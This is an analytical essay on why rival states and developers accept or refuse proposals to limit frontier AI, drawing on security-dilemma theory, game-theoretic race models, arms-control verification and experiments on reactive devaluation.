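# How Rivals Read Proposals to Restrain AI, and Why They Accept or Refuse Them

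## Why rivals read the same limit differently

A restraint proposal is an offer or demand that actors competing over a dangerous technology limit what they build, how fast they build it or how they use it. The naval powers negotiated one over battleships in the early 1920s, the United States made one for atomic energy in 1946, and since 2022 governments, companies and researchers have made many for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In many cases, the actor that is ahead in the technology (the leader) presents the limit as protection against a shared danger, while the actor trying to catch up (the follower) suspects it may be a way for the leader to stay ahead.

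Suppose the leader's largest AI training run so far used 100 units of compute, the processing power that comes mainly from specialised chips, and the follower's largest used 30. The leader proposes a two-year freeze, during which neither side may train a model with more compute than its own largest run so far.

The leader's engineers no longer trust their tests of their own models. They think a larger model might slip out of human control, and that such a model would harm both countries, whichever one trained it. They see a two-year freeze on compute growth as a real sacrifice. The follower looks at how the freeze would affect its position relative to the leader. Its compute has been doubling every six months and the leader's every year, so if both trends continue, the follower will have 480 units in two years and the leader 400. Under the freeze, the leader would stay at 100 units and the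 follower at 30.

The leader here holds the safeguard reading, the belief that a limit is meant to reduce a danger to everyone and would do so. The follower holds the dominance reading, the belief that a limit is meant to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, or would have that effect. Both can be true at once, since the freeze might halve the chance of a catastrophe and also keep the follower from taking first place. A leader can be sincere and still propose a limit that preserves its lead, so proof of good intentions addresses the follower's suspicion about the purpose but not the objection to the effect.

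Small changes in wording can reverse how each side reads a limit. If the ceiling were 100 units for both sides, the follower could catch up within a year while the leader added nothing, and the leader's generals would be the ones asking who benefits.

### Gains, fleets and promises

Relative gains are what an actor wins or loses compared with its rival. Both sides of the invented freeze may end up safer, but the follower may still refuse because the freeze would leave the leader further ahead than it would otherwise be. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that a state can encourage a rival to cooperate by letting it have more of the benefits, but only if those benefits do not make the rival better able to threaten the state later. He also noted that a state that stresses how much it gains from cooperation may imply that it is gaining much more than its rival.

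How much the ranking matters depends on what a lead makes possible. If a two-year lead in AI means somewhat better software, a follower can tolerate being behind. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the opposite assumption, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage. They point out that such an advantage would require a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. A follower that expects the jump has reason to treat second place as a threat to its survival.

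A follower may suspect a leader that has no hostile intent. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. His example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, and Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that no British naval victory could bring an army any nearer to Berlin. But the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, even if Britain had no wish to. In AI, a leader might stockpile chips so it can respond if someone else breaks a freeze, but the follower would see that the leader could use those chips to break the freeze itself.

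The dilemma gets worse when one side cannot imagine that it looks threatening, because it then takes the other's objections as evidence of bad intent. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A leader who reasons this way about a freeze will conclude that only a reckless rival could refuse it. But the dominance reading is sometimes correct, and Jervis does not recommend unlimited sympathy. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma well, read Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and were disastrously wrong.

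Even if rivals fully understood each other's motives, they would still face a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when keeping it may later be against one's interest. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, offers Finland in 1939 as a possible case. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, largely because they did not trust him not to use the islands as leverage for further demands. The two countries fought a costly war that, on Fearon's account, both had wanted to avoid. In Fearon's general model, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack.

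The freeze has the same structure if the leader also promises, for example, to sell the follower advanced chips when the two years are up. The leader is willing to offer this only because the follower is catching up. After a two-year freeze, the follower has lost that leverage and the leader has less reason to keep its promise. The follower would therefore be unwise to count on the chips, even if the leader is sincere when it makes the promise.

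Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several such breakdowns to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, and gives a condition for how large. Let $d$ be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and $\Delta$ the rise in the rival's chance of winning if the declining side waits. When both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now if

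$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. Smaller shifts leave room for a bargain.

Refusing a freeze is different from going to war, so the condition applies only by analogy, and I think it would be too strong to claim that its numbers are useful here.

The direction of the effect does carry over. A follower that thinks the shared danger is small sees little risk in refusing a limit, so even a modest loss of ground is reason enough to refuse. The larger it thinks the danger is, the more ground it will give up to accept the limit.

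### When both sides would rather stop

Some followers want the limit but refuse it because they don't trust the other side to keep it. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call it an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch a stag if they all hold their posts but lose it if one leaves to chase a rabbit. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes things worse, because they then have grounds to doubt him.

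Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With those payoffs, a side should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the required chance would rise to one half. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The disagreement over whether AI is a trust dilemma is therefore mostly about what a solo winner would get, which nobody has measured.

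Fearon doubts that a pure stag hunt would trouble two governments for long, since they could talk. That seems right if each knows that the other prefers joint restraint. But a government that secretly meant to race would also claim to prefer it, because the claim might get its rival to stop. Fearon himself explains why the rival then learns nothing from the claim. If a statement benefits the speaker and carries no penalty, every type of speaker will make it.

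A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by doing it. In the invented case, the leader might stop its largest training runs for six months before asking for anything, and let the follower's inspectors watch. The follower would go from 30 units to 60 in that time. A leader interested only in its lead would hate this, but one that feared the shared danger might accept the loss. More generally, Kydd (2000) states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies this idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, although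 the players were not risking their countries' security.

Some popular gestures are weak signals by this test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that sharing AI safety research would signal cooperative intentions. They also observe that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, which gives every state a reason to share such research. Sharing may be well worth doing for that reason, but a state seeking dominance would share too, so the gesture tells the follower little about whether the sharer is such a state.

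### Four questions for any limit

The follower expects to give up more than the leader under the freeze, even though the freeze sounds equal because each side stops where it is. By the follower's forecast, two more years without a freeze would add 300 units to the leader's total and 450 to the follower's, though the follower started with less than a third as much. Followers tend to count both sides' forgone gains, and a leader who counts only what it gives up itself will find their anger puzzling.

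Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Jervis thought inspection could relieve immediate worries and give warning of later ones, even though no inspector can guarantee what a government will want in ten years. He also favoured breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. Verification is most useful in a trust dilemma, where fear of cheating is the main obstacle. It does nothing about relative gains, because even a perfectly verified freeze still holds the follower at 30.

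Rivals judge a proposed limit partly by who proposed it and what else that actor is doing. People tend to value an offer less because an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. A leader's conduct gives a follower better grounds for suspicion than its identity does. If the leader proposes a freeze while cutting off the follower's supply of chips, the follower has reason to give the cutoff more weight, because the leader gives up more to impose it than to make the proposal.

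Whether a rival sees a limit as generous or insulting depends on what it expects to happen without one. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this from the leader's side. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of a fatal loss of control. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. Had it put the Chinese chance at 5 per cent, it would have held back. A follower makes the same calculation about the leader.

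Planners sometimes leave out the case in which both sides hold back. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommends building after considering what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, but it never mentions the possibility that neither would.

### A belief, a bargaining position or a message home

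A follower that publicly accuses a leader of seeking dominance may believe the accusation. It may also be holding out for better terms, or speaking to voters and party colleagues who would punish it for giving way. It can use the same words in all three cases, and it can be as insincere when it accepts a proposal as when it refuses one.

Historians can sometimes use archives to tell sincere views from pretended ones. Fearon's account of July 1914 draws on German documents that outsiders could not read at the time. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Because the message was private, it is fair evidence that he really did discount Russian warnings. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria, partly because looking like the aggressor could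 have lost him the support of the Social Democrats at home. He also pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference, so someone with only the public record would have thought he favoured mediation.

Acheson's remark about the guilty is harder to interpret. Jervis uses it to show that Acheson could not see how his treaty looked from Moscow. But Acheson was testifying to senators who were considering that treaty, so he had reasons to sound certain whatever he believed.

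The evidence on AI is mostly public statements, which support little more than tentative conclusions about what rivals believe. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public." They also say that some of the Americans who promote the story of a race probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat.

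Changing the terms of a proposal can reveal a little more about why a rival refused it. Suppose the follower denounces the two-year freeze as a plot, and the leader then offers a common ceiling of 100 units. If the follower accepts, it was objecting at least partly to the terms of the freeze. If it refuses in the same words as before, it may expect the leader to cheat, or it may never have wanted a limit at all, and observers cannot tell which from its speeches.

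## What arms-race models say about accepting a limit

Some followers refuse a limit because they would fall behind, others because they expect the leader to cheat, and many probably have both worries at once. A small calculation shows how the worries combine. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an actor accepts a limit if

$$(\text{cut in risk})\times L \;>\; (\text{loss of position})\times V \;+\; (\text{fear of cheating})\times K.$$

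The cut in risk is how much the limit lowers the chance of a shared catastrophe, and $L$ is how bad that catastrophe would be. The loss of position is how much the limit lowers the actor's chance of coming first, and $V$ is what coming first is worth to the actor. The fear of cheating is the probability the actor assigns to the rival breaking the limit, and $K$ is the harm the actor would suffer if that happened. In this example, $L=100$, $V=50$ and $K=20$.

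Both sides think the limit would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, a gain of 6. The leader expects to keep its position and puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, so its loss is only 2 and it accepts. The follower expects its chance of coming first to fall from 45 per cent to 20 per cent, a loss of 12.5. It also puts the chance of cheating at 30 per cent, which adds a loss of 6. Its total loss of 18.5 exceeds the gain, so it refuses.

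The leader could try to convince the follower that the danger is greater. If the follower came to put the chance of catastrophe without a limit at 20 per cent, and the limit still removed three fifths of that danger, the gain would rise only to 12 and the follower would still refuse. It would accept only if it put the danger at about 31 per cent or higher. Alternatively, the leader could change the terms so that the follower's chance of coming first falls only to 40 per cent, and better inspection lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating to 10 per cent. The follower's loss from the limit would then be 4.5, and it would accept without changing its view of the danger.

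| Terms | Follower's cost | Risk estimate it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 18.5 | 31% |
| Better inspection only | 14.5 | 24% |
| Smaller loss of position only | 8.5 | 14% |
| Both changes | 4.5 | 7.5% |

The follower's decision depends heavily on $L$. Setting $L$ at 100 makes the catastrophe only twice as bad as coming first is good. A follower that thought everyone might die could reasonably set $L$ at 1,000. It would then accept the original offer at a 10 per cent risk, with 60 in favour of accepting and 18.5 against. Convincing a follower that the catastrophe would be worse than it thought may therefore do more than convincing it that the catastrophe is more likely.

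The calculation also holds $V$ fixed as the danger grows. That can't be quite right, because coming first is worth little to a winner that loses control of what it has built.

### Cutting corners to come first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

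In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival with a working AI gets $1-e$, where $e$ is called enmity. If $e=0$, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e=1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A follower that expects to be at the winner's mercy has high enmity in this sense, however it feels about the other side.

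Nobody in the model offers or accepts a limit. The question is how much safety teams choose when each is doing the best it can given what the others do. Start with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each win it takes from a rival is worth $se$. But it also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ to the one win in $n$ that it would have had anyway. The two effects balance at

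$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and full enmity, each team chooses $s=0.5$, which gives an even chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, the danger disappears completely.

When every team can see every team's capability, the second team knows it must run with $\Delta$ less safety than the leader to catch up, where $\Delta$ is the capability gap between the best two teams. If the leader's safety is $s$, winning that way is worth $s-\Delta$ to the second team, while losing is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader can therefore deter the challenge by setting its safety at $\Delta/e$. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader builds an AI that has an 80 per cent chance of disaster, because the second team would gain by overtaking anything safer.

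There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Here the weak teams cut corners and the strong ones don't. Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| $\mu$ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
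| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper's most surprising result is that every row is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Knowing a rival's capability as well as one's own helps in some rows but not in others. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's, being close in capability is enough to make the winner reckless, and at high $\mu$ teams are more often close than both weak.

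The model's mechanism is more useful than its percentages, which I would not read as forecasts because every team has the same enmity and draws its capability from the same range. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in some situations teams should keep their progress secret, and they add in a footnote that this secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. A government that hides its progress to avoid a close race also withholds the information a rival would need before accepting a limit.

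### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model the best score always wins. Research also depends on luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. Two states face the same choice between safety and speed, but state $i$ now wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_i-k_j)]},$$

where $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety. The number $m$ is the race's decisiveness. When $m$ is low, the state that is behind often wins by luck, and when it is very high, the smallest lead settles the matter.

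A limit that puts a state behind hurts it more when decisiveness, $m$, is high. If two states are level and a limit would put one of them 0.3 behind, that state's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 43 per cent when $m=1$, and to 5 per cent when $m=10$. In the acceptance rule from the worked example, the loss of position is 3.7 in the first case and 22.6 in the second. With 2 added for a mild fear of cheating, the state accepts the limit when $m=1$ and refuses it when $m=10$. So two governments that agree about the danger can disagree about a limit if only one of them thinks a few months' lead in AI is decisive.

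Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. They also qualify the earlier result on information. At the settings they plot ($\mu=1.44$, enmity 0.9), a race in which states can see each other's capabilities is safer than one in which they can't if decisiveness is below 6, and riskier if it is above 6. The extra danger may be slight, though. If luck plays no part, their model reduces to the 2013 one, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent at those settings whether or not the states can see each other's capabilities.

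The paper matches its model to four historical cases. In one, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been treating its own satellite programme as urgent, launched a satellite four months later. In another, South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate well how visible and hidden progress can differ, but they can't test the theory because there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy.

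The basic model counts only the winner's carelessness. An extension that seems especially relevant to AI also counts the loser's, since both sides may run dangerous tests during the race. Each state's caution then protects both states but slows only the one that takes it, so each chooses less of it. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, neither state knows its own capability, and enmity is at its maximum, the chosen level of safety can fall by half. This supports a joint limit, because neither state will take enough care on its own.

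### A pause that serves both sides

Armstrong's teams can only choose how careful to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead has two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, so at $W=1$ the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm $C$, which can be larger than anything they could win. A winner that raced loses control 15 per cent of the time, while one that paused never does. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

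Let $p$ be a state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. It will pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-p)-1,$$

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-p)-1.$$

In these formulas $e$ is the usual mathematical constant, $s=0.85$ is the safety of a state that races, and $B=(1-s)/\sigma$ measures how much speed it gains. The quantity $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty, which works much like luck in the previous model. With $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the thresholds are:

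| | Level rivals | Leader, 88% to win | Follower, 12% to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | $C\ge 1.6$ | any $C$ | $C\ge 3.6$ |
| Pauses even if the rival races | $C\ge 8.9$ | $C\ge 1.4$ | $C\ge 16.4$ |

Evenly matched rivals both race when the cost is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does.

When the pair is unequal and $C$ is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower tries to race past it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, the follower pauses too, because it can count on the leader to do so. At every stage, the follower needs a higher estimate of the cost before it will pause, since it has less to lose by gambling.

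A smaller prize makes a pause easier. Reducing $W$ from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because it makes a state that cuts corners less sure of winning.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Neither fact affects the algebra, which is correct.

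A bigger reservation is that a joint pause in this model never weakens the follower's position relative to the leader. Each state has the same chance of winning whether both pause or both race, and one of them still builds superintelligence in the end, only more safely. The two-year freeze, by contrast, would have held a fast-growing follower at 30 units of compute. Loss of position accounted for 12.5 of the follower's 18.5 in the worked example, but in this model it is zero by assumption. The model therefore applies best to limits that don't change the ranking.

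### A follower who doubts the danger

Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma through a different argument. They start with an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that AI would give a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would be true if it did.

If superintelligence could defeat any army, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would keep pace, and the state would gain little by racing. Losing control of a system strong enough to defeat armies would also be terrible. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. On this argument, each state has so little to gain from winning that it should prefer joint restraint, and verification need not be perfect to sustain that restraint.

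The argument assumes that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence. A follower might doubt the danger in more than one way, with different consequences.

A rival state that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no wish to race for it, and might sign a ban on it because it would expect to give up nothing. But a ceiling on compute would also hold back the ordinary AI it wants for its factories and army, and it would see no benefit to offset that loss. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers are inclined to treat superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of anything like it.

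A follower that believes in the prize but not the danger is a harder case. Katzke and Futerman's illustration gives joint restraint a score of 10. Suppose that winning alone would be worth 14 if all went well and 0 if it ended in disaster. A follower that puts the chance of disaster at 40 per cent values racing alone at 8.4, so it would rather hold back with its rival. At 10 per cent, it values racing alone at 12.6 and will race even if it is certain that the leader has stopped. The follower prefers joint restraint only if it puts the chance of disaster above about 29 per cent.

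The leader may still be in a trust dilemma while this follower is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader understands that, it will race too. Perfect verification would not help, because the follower was never afraid that the leader would cheat.

Doubt about the danger has a similar effect in the moratorium model. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states accept the danger, and leave differing beliefs for later work. If a level rival still expects to gain the same speed by racing but puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent instead of 15, the cost of catastrophe at which it joins a pause rises from 1.6 to 6.8. At 1 per cent, it rises to about 38.

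I think the best reply Katzke and Futerman could make is that even a follower with no fear of losing control should fear war. But a follower that holds back because someone might bomb its data centres is giving in to a threat, and is unlikely to see the limit as a safeguard.

Better terms can persuade a follower to accept a limit even if it doubts the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The follower values those discoveries whatever it thinks of the risk. Experiments can show how much argument changes beliefs about risk, but the change needed for the follower to accept depends on what the leader offers.

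Generous terms carry a risk, though. The follower accepts more readily if it stays close to the leader, but in Armstrong's model, when each side can see the other's capability, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly find that when hostility is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. If a limit kept the two sides level and later collapsed, they might take less care over safety than if one had been far behind.

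### What inspectors learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from the idea that inspections could resolve the fear of cheating. A state can prove that it is not building weapons by giving inspectors enough access to its territory. If fear of cheating were the whole problem, arms control would therefore be common, but it is very rare.

Their explanation is that inspectors learn too much. A deal has to be transparent enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but secure enough that what its inspectors see does not help it win a war or an arms race. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out where its defences are weak. If access good enough to reassure one side would expose the other to attack, no deal will be acceptable to both.

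In their model, one state may try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs it $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If an attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability $\tau$. Peace saves both sides money, and the monitoring state can use that saving, $S$, to reward compliance. A deal without inspectors is possible if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k.$$

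The left side is the reward a cheating state could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where $G$ is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one that was caught and punished. The discount factor $\delta$ is close to 1 over short periods.

For example, let $\lambda=0.1$, $S=5$, $G=30$ and $k=1$. If spies and satellites alone would detect a failed attempt 20 per cent of the time, the left side is about 1.4 and the right side about 2, so the state would cheat. If inspectors raised detection to 80 per cent and learned nothing else, the left side would be 4.1 and the deal would hold. But inspectors also learn other things, which may tempt their own government to break the deal and attack.

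Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the Gulf War. On their account, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of this obstruction, inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. They also find that during the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

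In the worked example, better inspection reduced the follower's loss by 4, but the example did not count the secrets that inspectors might expose. The revised offer beat the follower's threshold by only 1.5, so the follower would refuse if it thought inspectors would expose secrets worth more than that.

An inspector who confirms the size of an AI training run might also learn how the data centre gets its power, which military systems run there or how its engineers train their models. Designs for AI verification try to confirm compliance while showing inspectors little else. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that AI can improve both monitoring and espionage, so better tools don't automatically make agreements easier.

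Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy until it succeeded. The largest data centres are already visible from above, and a state could keep its military systems in other buildings. They concede that identifying such a project would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. They also argue that the benefits of a treaty would be large enough for states to accept some exposure, but that again depends on the state believing in the danger.

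According to an article in War on the Rocks, AI rivals may have no balance of power to preserve if the winner of the race might gain a lasting monopoly. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on such a balance, with both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other.

### What two-player models leave out

These models treat each state as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is a problem and give the American electoral cycle as an example. A governing party might reject a limit that would help the country over twenty years if accepting it meant losing the next election. The $V$ in the acceptance rule would then include the party's hold on office.

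Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics matters mainly because hawks on each side demand intrusive inspections that the other side won't allow. That may be true of some Cold War negotiations, but it seems too neat as a general rule. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the simpler point that two governments have to be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter.

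Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams to a race raises the danger, except in some cases where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third or fourth serious competitor would leave less room for a pause. If the United States and China accepted a limit and another country did not, both could lose ground to it, and each would have to weigh that risk before signing.

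The models also assume a true gap between the two sides, even when the players can't see it. Governments have been badly wrong about such gaps. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 boast that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

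Missiles can be counted, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so rivals may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They add that even actors trying to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe.

Two rivals may both refuse a limit that treats them equally if each believes it is ahead. Suppose the limit would give each side an even chance of coming first, but each believes it would have a 60 per cent chance without one. Each then expects to lose 10 percentage points by accepting, which counts as a loss of 5 in the worked example. A mild fear of cheating adds 2, and the total of 7 exceeds the gain of 6, so both refuse. If each had put its own chance at 40 per cent, both would have expected the same limit to improve their position and accepted it.

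## Experiments on persuasion and on who makes the offer

In the models, each side weighs the terms of a limit and ignores who drafted it. A street survey from the 1980s suggests how much the drafter can matter. The psychologist Constance Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a nuclear disarmament plan in which both superpowers would halve their long-range weapons at once, then keep cutting for about fifteen years until neither had any left. The researchers told some people that President Reagan had proposed the plan, some that Gorbachev had, and others that unnamed policy analysts had.

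| Supposed author | Thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Everyone heard the same terms, but the plan scored 36 points lower when attributed to Gorbachev than when attributed to the analysts, and only 10 points higher when attributed to Reagan. These scores measure perceived relative gains, meaning which side people thought the plan favoured. They don't show how many people would have rejected the plan, since someone can think a treaty favours the other side and still want it.

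The same line of research found a similar effect without a foreign enemy. Stanford University was under pressure to sell its South African investments because of apartheid. Students liked the university's eventual plan more when it was hypothetical than after the university had announced it.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated it lower than those who believed it came from their own government. In a second study, which used a Palestinian plan, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated the plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Distance from the conflict doesn't seem to remove the effect. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, report that pro-Israeli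 Americans saw a hypothetical plan as even-handed if they thought Israelis had written it, and as biased in favour of the Palestinians if they thought Palestinians had.

Nationality explained only part of the reaction. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to a dovish Israeli government, Israeli Arabs and Jewish hawks both thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, even though the hawks were judging their own country's government. Jewish doves did not see it that way. The hawks presumably distrusted the politicians behind the plan.

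An American president who wanted a limit on AI would face the same distrust at home. In a series of survey experiments, *Hawks, Doves and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that American voters had more confidence in a conciliatory move towards an enemy when a hawkish president made it. A hawkish president may therefore be the one best able to win voters' support for a limit, but also the one whose motives the rival trusts least.

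### When it makes sense to discount a rival's offer

A pedestrian could justify marking down a plan because Gorbachev had proposed it. He was unlikely to propose something that hurt the Soviet Union, and his staff knew far more about Soviet missiles than she did, so his offer was evidence about the plan's merits. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, argues more generally that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably take an enemy's support for it as a warning. It credits this point to psychologists who studied the bias, citing Maoz and colleagues and Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

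A rough calculation shows how much distrust the survey result would require. Suppose a pedestrian starts out 80 per cent sure that the plan is at least fair to the United States, and drops to 44 per cent on hearing Gorbachev's name. In odds, that is

$$\frac{0.44}{0.56}\approx\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{1}{5}.$$

For the survey's answers to make sense, a respondent would have to think Gorbachev about five times as likely to offer a plan if it favoured the Soviet Union as if it were fair or favoured the United States. This loosely treats the answers of a crowd as one person's probabilities. But many Americans of the period could reasonably have held that view of a Soviet leader, so the survey cannot show that anyone reasoned badly.

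A rival's support for a plan should also count less against it when the two sides' interests conflict less. If both would die in the same catastrophe, the leader has a reason unrelated to its lead for offering a limit, so the offer is weaker evidence of a trick. A follower that thinks the catastrophe is invented has to find another motive, and dominance is the obvious one. Persuading a follower that the danger is real could therefore make it value the limit more and find the leader's motive easier to believe.

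To separate bias from inference, an experiment needs an offer that reveals nothing about what the rival wants. Two players could bargain over known sums of money, with both knowing that a computer picks the offer at random. If people still value the offer less when it appears under their opponent's name, they cannot be inferring anything from it, so they are either biased or willing to give up money to see the opponent do badly. The experimenters could then repeat the game and let the opponent choose the offer. Any further drop in how much people value it would measure inference.

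Surveys can do a weaker version of this. Researchers could tell every respondent that both governments support a plan and vary only who drafted it, so that respondents could infer less from the drafter's name. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* did nearly the reverse, keeping the proposer fixed and varying the rival's response. Israeli Jews read a news report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected a concession proposed by Israel, and the reported reaction changed how they rated the concession. This shows that people use a rival's response to judge what an offer is worth, but it doesn't show whether they do so sensibly.

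In their third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people understand the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. Such differences seem likely to matter for AI, where "safety inspection" could mean anything from a questionnaire to foreign engineers in a data centre. But they would not settle the argument about bias, because a reader who gives a vague clause its most threatening meaning may have correctly guessed its author's intent.

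The Stanford result is harder to defend as a reasonable inference. Students learned from the announcement that the university was willing to adopt the plan. This might mean that the plan required little sacrifice from the university or that the university could have gone further, but neither would change what the plan did about apartheid.

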